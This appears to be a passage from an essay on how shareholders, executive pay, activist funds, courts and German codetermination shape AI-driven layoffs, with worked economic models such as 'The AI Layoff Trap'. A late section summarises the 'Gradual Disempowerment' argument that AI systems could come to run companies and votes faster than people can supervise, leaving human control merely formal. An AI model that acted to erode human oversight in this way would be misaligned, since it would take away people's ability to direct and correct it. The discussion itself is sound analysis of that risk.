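On 26 February 2026 Block, the US payments company behind Square and Cash App, said it would cut more than 4,000 jobs. BingX's *Block to cut 4,000+ jobs for AI-era pivot; shares jump over 20%* cites a company filing that gives the workforce as 10,205 before the cut and just under 6,000 after it. Fortune (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey, Block's co-founder and chief executive, told shareholders that a much smaller team using the company's own tools "can do more and do it better". The shares had closed at $54.53 and rose about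 26% in after-hours trading, to nearly $69. An executive holding a million shares would have gained more than $14 million on paper.

Block's managers had specific reasons to credit AI. Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, told Fortune (2026) that new tools, including Goose, which Block had built itself, made leaders confident that smaller teams could handle substantial work. The company also wasn't in obvious trouble, as its quarterly gross profit had grown 24% in a year.

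But investors learned about the job cuts at the same time as Block's results and new profit forecast. SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) reports that adjusted earnings were 65 cents a share, one cent above forecasts, while revenue fell slightly short. Block also raised its profit forecast, according to Payment Expert (2026). Companies that release good financial news alongside job cuts tend to get a milder reaction from investors. *Managing the Downside of Downsizing* (2023) found broad support for this in nearly 1,500 announcements by large US companies between 2001 and 2020.

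The cut would also have raised profits without any AI. If each job cost Block $200,000 a year, removing 4,200 would save $840 million a year. At that rate, Block would recover its expected one-off charges of $450 million to $500 million in about seven months. An investor who thought Dorsey was wrong about AI could still have bought the shares if they believed Block employed more people than it needed.

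According to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, and had already gone through rolling job cuts. On 7 February, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of staff could lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. Less than three weeks later, the figure was over 40%. The AI tools can't have improved that much in between, so either managers had already planned the deeper cut or they changed their minds about how far to rely on the software.

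The share price rose before anyone had seen the smaller workforce do the job, and the rise doesn't establish which explanation is right. But it showed other chief executives how much a large cut could be worth to them. Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

Investors may also come to expect similar cuts at rival companies. *Rival Growth Prospects and Equity Prices*, an older study of mass layoffs, found that when an announcement counted as good news for the company that made it, rivals' shares rose by an average of 0.44% over three days. Investors seem to have read the layoffs as news about the whole industry. A rival that keeps all its staff may then have to explain why to investors, and it also risks losing business to cheaper competitors.

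### Most AI layoffs have not had this reward

Block appears to be an exception. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports the bank's analysis of recent layoffs at listed companies. Shares fell by an average of 2% even when companies attributed the cuts to benign causes such as automation. The analysts concluded that investors didn't believe the explanation. The companies that cut jobs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs than others in their industries, and slower growth in profits. They may have cut jobs because they needed to save money, but attributed the cuts to technology.

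Business researcher Mark Ma describes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) how his team examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Share prices barely moved on average after AI-related layoffs, and the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of cases. Ma attributes this to hidden costs, above all the effect on employees who fear for their jobs. Comments about AI in employee reviews on Glassdoor were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and companies whose employees disliked AI were less productive.

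Low productivity could cause low morale rather than result from it, since people at struggling companies have more reason to resent new software. And if share prices barely react to layoffs, investors might have already expected the cuts, as the trading after ChatGPT's release would suggest, rather than seen hidden costs in them.

| Source | Job cuts covered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
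| Farber and Hallock | 4,273 announcements by large US companies, 1970–1999 | Excess return over three days | −0.3% on average; about zero in the 1990s |
| Clifford, on Goldman Sachs's analysis | Layoffs in 2025 that companies put down to causes such as automation | Average share price reaction | −2% |
| Fortune, on Ma's research | AI-related layoffs at US public companies over five years | Average share price reaction | Close to zero |

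The broadcaster CNBC made a simpler count, which the Czech newspaper e15 describes in *Velké firmy nahradily zaměstnance umělou inteligencí, investoři je za to potrestali*. Of 23 companies that had linked job cuts to AI, 13 later traded below their announcement-day price, by an average of 25%. Fewer companies gained, and their average gain was smaller, so all 23 together must have lost more than 3% on average.

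However, CNBC compared share prices over months without subtracting the market's overall movement. Shares in Salesforce, which sells business software, were among those that fell, but this may have been because investors feared that AI would compete with its products, regardless of its staffing decisions. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) tracked shares for three days around several pieces of AI news. After one event in February 2026, it found the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue AI most directly threatened.

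Companies sometimes reverse AI-driven cuts without any push from the stock market. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, froze hiring and boasted that AI could replace its workers. Clifford reports that in May 2025 the company's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, resumed hiring so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna did not list its shares until that September, so a falling public share price did not force the change. Siemiatkowski said he made it because of what customers expected of the brand.

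Some evidence suggests that investors prefer AI that helps employees. *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (2026) bases this conclusion on contrasting cases, but a few cases can't rule out that other differences between the companies explain the results. Chief executives don't seem to recognize this preference. Clifford quotes a colleague as saying that among the heads of the largest US companies, "having fewer employees is becoming a badge of honor". Expecting a reward for cutting staff can influence managers even if most of them never receive it.

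### Executive pay

Boards can use bonuses to give executives a personal incentive to deliver the profit shareholders want. This can affect automation even if few pay plans mention AI. An executive who earns more when operating costs fall will look for work that software can do more cheaply, and one who holds a lot of shares will care how investors might react to a layoff.

The incentive is most dangerous when the company pays the bonus before the harm appears. Suppose the insurer pays its head of claims 2% of any first-year saving. If the claims model saves $10 million, the bonus is $200,000. The risk of a penalty could still make the plan a loss for shareholders, but a regulator might take four years to impose one, and the head of claims may have left with the bonus by then.

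Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on certain accounting errors. That rule would not help here, because the insurer did save $10 million and its accounts were correct. The board would have to write its own rule. For example, it could hold back the bonus for four years and cancel it if doctors found too many wrongful denials.

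Kevin Hallock's *Layoffs, Top Executive Pay, and Firm Performance* (1998) used US data from 1987 to 1995 to test whether boards reward chief executives for cutting jobs. Chief executives whose companies had announced layoffs were paid more and received larger raises than others. But these companies also differed in other ways, such as size, and the advantage disappeared when Hallock compared each company with itself over time. This result is evidence against a direct bonus for layoffs. It does not rule out an indirect reward from shares that rise in value, which was large at Block.

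Some employers have begun paying staff for using AI. In 2025 the British law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff a £1 million bonus pool if they entered a million prompts into Microsoft's Copilot in a year, or about £1 per prompt, regardless of the answer's quality. Shoosmiths is owned by its partners rather than outside shareholders, and a prompt that helps a lawyer draft a letter is fairly harmless. A target at an insurer for the share of claims handled without human help would be much worse, because the easiest way to meet it would be to automate decisions on difficult claims too.

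### Activist funds

An activist fund buys a stake in a company it considers badly run and presses for changes that will raise the share price. If the board resists, the fund can nominate its own candidates for director and ask the other shareholders to elect them. Unlike campaigners who file advisory proposals, the fund can threaten directors with losing their seats.

A fund can speed up automation without demanding AI. Suppose the insurer collects $5 billion a year in premiums and spends 12% of that on administration, while a rival spends 10%. An activist fund points out that closing the gap would save $100 million a year and proposes three new directors. The board settles and promises the savings. Managers then divide the $100 million among their departments, and the head of claims gets a savings target like the one at CVS, with little time to meet it. Replacing reviewers with software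 is one of the few ways to meet it quickly, so the board's promise makes that software hard to refuse, even though no director chose it.

In October 2024, Southwest Airlines settled with the activist fund Elliott and gave five of the fund's candidates seats on its board. The following February, it announced the first mass layoffs in its history, cutting about 1,750 office jobs, or 15% of its corporate staff. The airline was cutting costs in general, so the case is evidence about what activists can achieve rather than about AI.

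In *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), Alon Brav, Wei Jiang and Hyunseob Kim examined how activist hedge funds' campaigns affect workers. They used US Census records to compare factories whose owners had been targeted with similar factories elsewhere. In the three years after a fund intervened, the typical target became more efficient. Its employees' productivity rose, but their hours and wages stagnated. Factories that the target sold also became more productive under their new owners.

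Brav and colleagues tested and rejected the explanation that activists pick companies that were about to improve, along with others, such as a natural recovery after bad years. Some doubt remains because funds choose their targets carefully, often using information that researchers cannot see. The study's evidence on productivity also comes from manufacturing, where workers' output is fairly easy to count. If an insurer handles more claims per reviewer by refusing care that it should have covered, a simple measure of output would also count that as higher productivity.

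### What happened to workers before AI

Two broader studies examine whether workers do worse when shareholders have more influence. They are relevant to what companies may do with AI, though neither is about AI and both use data from before ChatGPT.

In *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor* (2022), Antonio Falato, Hyunseob Kim and Till von Wachter used Census records of US workplaces from 1982 to 2015 to study what happened when large institutional investors came to own more of the company that owned a workplace. Employment and wages fell, particularly where few workers belonged to unions and where people had little choice of employer. Shareholders earned higher returns, but workers did not become more productive. Falato and colleagues conclude that shareholders' gains came mostly at workers' expense, and that the growth of concentrated institutional ownership could explain about a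 quarter of the long decline in labour's share of income.

The main objection is again about cause and effect, since large investors may buy into companies they expect to shed workers. Falato and colleagues allow for shocks to industries and local economies and study sudden, large increases in ownership, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. Their estimate for the whole economy is less certain than the one for individual workplaces, because workers who lose a job at one company may find one at another.

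*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, by Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire (2022), compared companies that appointed a chief executive with a business degree to companies that did not. Within five years of such an appointment, wages were about 6% lower in the United States and 3% lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been. Labour's share of the company's income fell by five percentage points in the United States and three in Denmark. Sales, investment and employment grew no faster. When demand for a company's exports rose, only managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with employees.

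A board that wants to hold down wages might look for a manager with a business degree, in which case the degree would reflect the board's plans rather than cause lower wages. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues studied appointments that followed the death or retirement of the previous manager. The timing of these appointments is close to accidental, but the board still chooses the successor. In Denmark, the researchers could also use the influence of role models on students' choice of degree, and the results suggested that the education itself lowered wages.

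These business-trained managers paid people less but did not employ fewer of them, so the study offers no direct evidence that they automate more. Both this study and Falato and colleagues' work show that owners can take a larger share without the company becoming more productive. If that pattern holds for AI, a company could raise its profits by replacing staff with software that does the job no better, or somewhat worse. Brav and colleagues did find gains in efficiency, so the outcome probably depends on what the particular shareholders ask for.

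### Showing a return on AI spending

Directors who have approved a large AI budget want to know what the company gained from it, and many companies have gained very little so far. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Ma cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies.

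These surveys record what managers believe, and AI tools have improved so quickly that answers from early 2026 may soon be out of date. The way companies count gains is also part of the problem. Suppose the insurer spends $1 million a year on an AI assistant that lets its 100 reviewers work 10% faster. That is equivalent to adding ten reviewers, worth about $1.7 million a year. But if the number of claims stays the same and everyone keeps their job, the accounts show only the $1 million cost. If the insurer dismisses ten people, the accounts show a net gain of about $700,000. The reviewers could instead spend the time checking denials more carefully, which might be a better use of it, but the benefit would not appear in the budget.

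A manager who must prove a return has a strong reason to cut staff. Ma's team found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rose along with announcements of AI investment. Some companies made the cuts first to free up money for AI. DL News' *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* reports that Amazon's chief financial officer attributed 16,000 layoffs in January 2026 to cost reductions as the company increased its AI spending. In the same month, Pinterest, an image-sharing site, cut about 15% of its staff while moving resources to AI products. Both companies may have cut jobs to pay for AI without having automated the work.

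Cutting staff doesn't appear to produce higher returns from AI. According to Fortune (2026), the consultancy Gartner found that companies with high returns from AI had reduced their workforces about as often as companies with small returns or worse results. The companies with the largest gains used AI to make their employees more effective. The comparison shows that layoffs are a poor guide to which companies are getting high returns, but it doesn't establish that layoffs harm returns. A board could use it to question a manager who presents job cuts as proof that an AI project has worked.

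### When investors hold companies back

Weak returns give shareholders a financial reason to slow automation. If the insurer spends $20 million on a model that saves $5 million, its shareholders lose money and should want the board to stop. The fall in share prices that Goldman Sachs found suggests investors distrust some companies that present job cuts as technological progress. A chief executive who expects a 2% fall rather than a 26% rise may wait until the software has been shown to work.

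Investors sometimes object publicly to technology spending. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter, a Meta shareholder, published a letter asking the company to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce yearly capital spending by at least $5 billion and limit its investment in virtual worlds. That week, Meta's share price fell by about a quarter in one day after the company announced its results and spending plans. Two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 layoffs. Its capital spending, mostly on data centres for AI, has since more than doubled.

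Investors can also be patient about spending. Most of those EY interviewed in late 2025 did not expect quick profits from AI. A board disappointed by a project can cancel it or conclude that managers haven't cut enough jobs to make it profitable. Few shareholders have asked companies even to measure how automation affects workers, as the vote at Walmart showed.

A demand for returns can also favour the wrong projects. Suppose the insurer is testing two AI tools and has money to keep one. The first finds evidence that reviewers have overlooked, so they wrongly deny fewer claims and wrongly approve fewer. The savings and extra payments roughly cancel out, so the tool appears to earn nothing. The second denies more claims, some of them wrongly, and few patients appeal. It could earn much more than the first, since CVS estimated that denials saved it far more than automating approvals would.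 If shareholders judge the tools only by their returns, the insurer will keep the second one.

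## Harms that fall outside the company that causes them

A shareholder who owns stock only in an insurer profits from its wrongful denials of claims as long as nobody makes the insurer pay for them. But much of the stock in large companies belongs to diversified investors, such as index funds and pension funds, which hold shares in most of the market. One company's decisions can therefore cost these investors money at another. Some scholars and activists hope that diversified investors will restrain companies whose automation does damage elsewhere. Their financial reason to do so depends on how much the damage reduces other companies' profits.

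### A market with four companies

Suppose four companies share a market equally. Each pays $16 million a year in wages for work that rented software could do for $6 million, so each can save $10 million a year by automating. The dismissed workers used to spend all their wages on the four companies' products, and they find no other jobs. Each company that automates therefore removes $16 million of annual sales from the market. If the companies' other costs stay the same, the lost sales reduce their combined profits by $16 million, and each company bears $4 million of that.

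A company that automates alone saves $10 million and loses $4 million in sales, for a gain of $6 million. The table shows how much one company's profit changes, in millions of dollars, depending on how many rivals automate.

| Rivals that automate | If the company holds back | If it automates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +6 |
| One | −4 | +2 |
| Two | −8 | −2 |
| Three | −12 | −6 |

Each of the four companies is $6 million better off automating, whatever its rivals do. So all four automate, and each ends up $6 million worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other not to automate does not help, because each company would gain $6 million by breaking its promise.

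When automating saves one of N companies s but causes a loss of d to the market's total profits, shared equally among the companies, that company automates if s is greater than d/N. Someone who owned all N companies would want it to automate only if s is greater than d. In this market, d/N is $4 million and d is $16 million, so a company would automate for any saving between those amounts, against the common owner's wishes. If there were only two companies, each would bear $8 million of the loss and still automate, while a monopolist would bear all of it and keep its workers.

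### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out a fuller version of this model. In theirs, the loss from replacing one worker is

d = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend in this market, and η is the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits replace. In the four-company example, λ is 1 and η is zero, so d equals the whole wage.

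In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, companies also choose how much of their work to automate, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. Let s be what a company saves by automating a task, d the revenue that all N companies together lose as a result, and k the rate at which the difficulty rises. Each company automates a share (s − d/N)/k of its tasks, while a common owner would choose (s − d)/k. In one illustration, there are seven companies, software costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the companies' market, new income replaces 30% of what workers lose, and k equals the wage. Each company then automates 65% of its tasks, although their combined profits would be highest at 35%. These values illustrate how the model works and are not estimates from data.

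More productive AI widens the gap, because each company hopes to take customers from its rivals by producing more, but the gains cancel out when all of them do it. Falling wages make automation less attractive but don't close the gap, and neither does the entry of new companies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine six remedies and find that only a tax on each automated task removes the problem entirely. The tax has to equal the loss that falls on rivals, which is $12 million in the four-company market. A company that automated would then save $10 million but pay $12 million in tax and lose $4 million in sales, so it would keep its workers instead. A universal basic income would not change the decision, because it would raise sales by the same amount whether or not the company automated.

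The result depends on several assumptions. If displaced workers soon earn as much elsewhere, d falls to zero and companies automate the right amount. If they earn more, companies automate too little. The gap also narrows if owners spend their extra profits in the same market. The model covers one market and one period. Its companies are identical and, in the basic version, produce a fixed amount. When customers have less to spend, prices fall until everything sells, so every lost dollar of sales is a lost dollar of profit. Real companies would cut production and buy fewer supplies, which would reduce their own losses but pass some of them on to suppliers.

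Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to be visible. They suggest looking for industry-wide declines in profit while companies in that industry lay off many people. Event studies of layoffs would miss a loss that lowered every company's shares equally, because they subtract the market's movement.

### When workers bear the loss

If the same four companies sell only to foreign customers, automation no longer reduces their sales, because the dismissed workers never bought their products. If all four automate, their common owner gains $40 million a year and the workers lose $64 million in wages. Automating is in the interest of each company and of the owner, so the owner's diversification doesn't protect the workers.

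Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. In the original market, the common owner objects only if more than $10 million of each $16 million in lost wages comes back as lost profit. If the workers spend half their wages with the four companies, d is $8 million and the owner gains $2 million from each company that automates. The result is the same if the workers spend everything there but recover half their income. (When each task is harder to automate than the last, the common owner would still want somewhat less automation than the companies choose, but not none.)

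An investor who also owned shops, banks and food makers would count the sales those companies lose when workers lose wages. But workers spend part of their wages on rent to private landlords and on goods from companies with no listed shares. A shop that loses $100 of sales also saves most of what it would have paid for the goods. A typical diversified owner's loss of profit is therefore probably much smaller than the workers' loss of wages.

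Other economists have found reasons for excessive automation that don't involve lost customers. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2023) study displaced workers who take a long time to find new jobs and can't borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime. Companies and these workers then place different values on the effects of automation over time, and Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should tax automation on efficiency grounds. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that this problem would arise even with a single company.

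*Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) is more hopeful about jobs, because new kinds of work can replace those that machines take over. It also warns that companies may automate too fast and neglect other technologies that would raise productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but is only slightly more productive than they were. Their example is industrial robots in cities that depend on car making, where lower-paid workers lost out and the owners' profits rose.

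| Model | Why companies automate too much | Would an owner of every company object? | What would remove the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Most of the lost sales fall on rivals | Yes, because total profits suffer | Displaced workers soon earn as much elsewhere, or a tax covers rivals' losses |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers move slowly and can't borrow enough | Not for the sake of profit | Workers find new jobs quickly or can borrow |
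| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Companies choose automation over more productive technologies | Only if the alternatives would earn more | New work for people appears fast enough, and companies invest in better technologies |

Diversified owners have a clear financial reason to slow automation only in the first model. In the others, they may profit from automation while workers lose.

### The case for restraint by diversified owners

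In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), James Hawley and Andrew Williams applied the term "universal owner" to institutions that hold a small part of nearly every large company. Such an institution can't escape a harm by selling its shares in the company that causes it, because the harm also affects its other holdings. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon used this reasoning to explain why big investors press oil companies to cut emissions. A fund may lose money on its oil shares and still gain overall if climate change does less damage to the rest of its portfolio.

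Jeffrey Gordon makes a narrower argument in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022). Investors can protect themselves against trouble at one company by holding many others, but not against a risk that hits the whole market. He wants index funds to concentrate on these market-wide risks, including climate change, financial crises and social instability. A fund might accept lower returns at some companies if that made the whole portfolio safer. Mass unemployment could well count as a source of social instability, so under Gordon's theory a fund could object to very rapid automation even if it could not identify the lost customers.

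The theory is less useful to the insurer's patients. Suppose the wrongful denials save the insurer $10 million and leave listed hospital companies with $3 million in unpaid bills. An investor who owns the same percentage of the insurer and the hospitals still gains, because the insurer saves more than the hospitals lose. The patients' pain and lost savings barely affect any company's share price.

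In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that many shareholders care about harm to other people, apart from its effect on their portfolios, and that companies should follow those wishes. They disagree with the common view that a company should earn as much as it can and let shareholders give the money to charity, because some harms cost much less to avoid than to repair. The insurer can have doctors check its denials, while its shareholders would have to find the patients afterwards and pay for their care, which would come too late for some of them.

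Suppose the model saves $10 million and costs patients $30 million. Shareholders who care half as much about a patient's dollar as about their own would count the harm as $15 million and vote to stop the model. If they care only a quarter as much, they would count it as $7.5 million and keep the model. Weighing harms this way can protect patients and workers whose losses never affect another company's profits, but only if shareholders care enough about them. The low vote for a report on automation at Walmart suggests they may not, though it is weak evidence about ordinary savers, because fund managers cast most of their votes without asking them. Railpen's policy on egregious social harm comes closer to Hart and Zingales's approach, since it applies even if the harm doesn't affect Railpen's other shares.

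### What gets in the way

Diversified owners face the same free-rider problem as any other investor, and they also have to persuade nearly every company to hold back. Suppose three of the four companies in the example agree to act together. Each automation would save the group $10 million but cost it $12 million, so the three would hold back. The fourth would automate anyway, and any of the three could gain $6 million by doing the same. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that companies can't easily observe how much their rivals have automated or reverse their own automation.

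A common owner has one advantage over the companies because it votes at all four and does not depend on their promises to each other. However, an index fund that owns 5% of each company can only request changes.

Executives' interests differ from the fund's. If a chief executive owns 1% of one company, their share of its profit rises by $60,000 when it automates, while an investor with 1% of all four companies loses $60,000. Paying executives in their own company's shares therefore encourages them to ignore rivals' losses. A bonus tied to the whole market's profits would remove the conflict but give executives little reason to run their own company well.

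Competition law is a further risk, since an investor who asks four rivals to limit automation may appear to be organising a cartel. In November 2024, Texas and several other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. The concern is reasonable, because if AI lets companies make more at lower prices, an agreement to limit automation keeps prices up, and customers pay for the owners' higher profits. An investor runs less risk by asking each company separately for safety checks than by asking all of them to keep a certain number of workers.

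Even a willing owner would struggle to measure the harm. In the four-company market, the owner should object to automation if displaced workers recover less than 37.5% of their lost income and support it if they recover more. When the companies had to decide, nobody could accurately predict how much the workers would recover. The owner would also need to know where the workers shopped and how much profit those shops made on each sale. Climate change is also hard to price, but investors can at least measure an oil company's emissions in tonnes.

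Finally, it is not clear that fund managers should have this power. The richest tenth of US households own more than four-fifths of household-owned shares, and many of the workers whose jobs are at stake own none. Votes on a company's social effects would therefore mostly reflect the wishes of the rich, or fund managers' guesses about those wishes. Acemoglu (2022) writes that workers who suffer from excessive automation, in rich and developing countries alike, have no voice in how technology develops. Greater activism by BlackRock would not give them a voice, but a legislature could, and it could also impose the tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend.

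### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

Shareholder activist James McRitchie tried to turn diversified-owner theory into a legal duty by suing Meta's directors, Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg as officers, and Zuckerberg as controlling shareholder. *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024) reports that The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that wants investors to focus on the whole market's returns, supported the suit.

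In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) rejects McRitchie's argument that directors must run Meta in the way that is best for the economy as a whole. McRitchie reasoned that Delaware directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and that sensible stockholders diversify. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023. In this argument, a diversified investor's returns depend mainly on the market, which follows the economy over time.

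He alleged that they had done the opposite, citing news reports about internal documents that a whistleblower had disclosed. According to those reports, Meta's own research found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and Meta took no action because it needed young users. The company also changed Facebook's algorithm to promote reshared posts, which increased engagement but spread misinformation and anger. When shareholders proposed reports on such harms in 2022, the board opposed them and pointed to $5 billion in safety spending. Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

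McRitchie also claimed that the directors had a conflict of interest. Meta requires its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock, and Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $67.6 billion. The directors would gain if Meta did well at other companies' expense, while most shareholders would lose. When Delaware judges find such a conflict, they can set aside the business judgment rule and make directors prove that a decision was entirely fair. Meta's directors would then have had to show that their decisions did not harm the economy. McRitchie asked the court to change the law if it did not already require this, perhaps starting with a pilot for companies big enough to affect the whole economy.

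The defendants agreed that they ran Meta for the benefit of its shareholders as owners of the company, and replied that Delaware law required this. Laster dismissed the case on 30 April 2024. He assumed McRitchie's factual allegations were true, so the decision did not clear Meta of causing harm.

Laster found that the Delaware Supreme Court's decisions all rest on directors' duties to the shareholders of one company. The rules on conflicts make sense only on that basis. If a company is up for sale and one of its directors also owns part of the buyer, Delaware judges treat the stake as a possible conflict. Under McRitchie's theory, however, owning part of both companies could make a director more trustworthy.

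Laster also traced the duty back to the early nineteenth century. In an 1832 New York case, directors of a coal-mining company had used shareholders' money to speculate in stocks. The judge held that directors who misuse the company's funds must repay the loss. Laster reasoned that shareholders entrust a company only with the money they put into it, not the rest of their wealth, so directors have a duty to increase the value of that investment.

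The judge wrote that McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", which lawmakers can address with regulation or taxes. He was not persuaded that a new fiduciary duty would work better, and as a trial judge he could not overturn the state Supreme Court's decisions. The scholars McRitchie cited did not call for a new duty either. Gordon and another law professor, John Coffee, argue that investors should vote with their whole portfolios in mind, and that existing law would protect directors who went along with them.

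Laster thought McRitchie had exaggerated how narrow the existing duty is. Directors may consider effects on society and the economy when this serves the company's long-term value, and a company that does enough harm to become a pariah will not prosper for long. For the four companies in the example, the duty still favours automation. Each board should count the $6 million its own company gains and can ignore the $12 million its rivals lose. A board that wanted to limit automation would need a reason connected to its own company, such as the risk of losing skilled staff. Judges would seldom question an honest reason of this kind, so the law gives boards considerable freedom to limit automation but never requires them to do so.

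Companies can also write a different duty into their charters. The Delaware Court of Chancery discussed charter provisions that would limit the company's purpose, limit the powers of the company or its directors, or change the directors' duties directly. At an existing company, the board has to propose a charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the votes normally have to approve it. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the diversified shareholders McRitchie wanted to protect could not adopt one without him.

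### Companies that need fewer people

Companies in the four-company market suffer when workers lose their wages, because those workers are their customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if companies come to need people much less, both as workers and as customers.

Companies today need people as both workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for more than a century. A company has to offer wages people will accept and products they want, whatever its managers think about human welfare. People can also put pressure on it by striking, boycotting its products or refusing to work there. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken these pressures. A strike is less effective if software can do the strikers' jobs, and people without wages have little to spend.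 Companies may then earn more by supplying other automated businesses than by serving households.

Companies can come to rely on AI in place of people even if no AI system seeks power and no manager wants that outcome. Those that keep close human oversight may lose business to rivals that let AI make decisions faster. Investors may prefer companies that can expand by copying software instead of training people. Managers and workers may stop developing skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

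Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive state payments, but they have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

In the four-company model, d shrinks as human customers matter less. Rivals then lose little when a company dismisses its workers, so an owner of every company has less financial reason to object. The protection that diversified-owner theory predicts would therefore weaken as people came to need it more.

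Shareholders would keep their legal rights, but those rights are useful only to people who know what they want changed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and at too large a scale for people to supervise closely. If one AI system makes a company's decisions, another writes the board's reports and a third casts the fund manager's votes, shareholders could keep formal control of the company without directing it.

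Kulveit and colleagues also cite the writer Beren Millidge, who doubts that owning capital is enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost influence to entrepreneurs. The comparison fits index-fund investors poorly, because they automatically buy into successful new companies once these go public, whereas the landowners mostly held on to land. It fits better if the most important AI companies stay private or their founders keep voting control.

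Critics question how far the process would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this account alongside a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, companies would still need people for work the software could not do, and those people would keep some bargaining power. Labour's share of income also remained stable for a long time through earlier waves of automation, which counts against the theory, although earlier machines replaced particular tasks and AI may be able to do most kinds of mental work.

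A defender of shareholder control could add that owners have never had to be useful to keep their rights. Retired people own and vote shares without working for the company, and the law protects them anyway. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the law itself depends on governments that need their citizens. A state that raised most of its taxes from AI companies and automated its police would have less reason to protect ordinary people's property. They compare it to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. This argument is more speculative than the economic one because it requires governments to change as well as companies.

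Their proposed remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems' ownership of assets, and higher taxes on revenue from AI. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since companies would profit from evading them and countries without them might grow faster. They also want better measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Shareholders could ask companies for both figures now.

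## Boards that do not answer to shareholders alone

Shareholders elect the directors of most listed companies, so directors who give up profit to protect workers or customers risk losing their seats. But in Germany, employees elect some directors, and directors of public benefit corporations have to weigh the interests of people who own no shares. At OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, a nonprofit and a trust, respectively, choose most or all of the board.

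### Worker directors and works councils in Germany

A large German company has two boards. The management board runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints the managers, monitors them and can dismiss them. Under a system called codetermination, employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 employees and half of it at those with more than 2,000. Even at the larger companies, the shareholders' representatives can still outvote the employees' side, because they can choose the chair, who has an extra vote when the board is tied.

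Suppose the hypothetical insurer is German and has 3,000 employees. Its supervisory board has six representatives of shareholders and six of employees. If the two sides disagree about the claims model, the chair votes a second time and the project goes ahead. The board might never vote on the model, since managers need its approval only for certain important transactions, such as large acquisitions.

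Employees have stronger rights over software through the works council, which staff can elect at any workplace with at least five employees. An employer needs the council's consent before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which includes most software that logs what each user does. If the employer and council can't agree, a conciliation committee made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. By contrast, the worker council that campaigners proposed at Amazon could only have made recommendations.

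The insurer's claims system would record how fast each reviewer worked and how often they departed from its recommendations. A works council could refuse consent until managers promised not to discipline people for disagreeing with the software, as naviHealth's staff risked being disciplined for doing. Since 2021 German law has also made it easier for works councils to bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, to assess an AI system. But a works council has this right to refuse only if the employer can use the system to monitor staff. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT at work, because they used private accounts that the employer couldn't see into.

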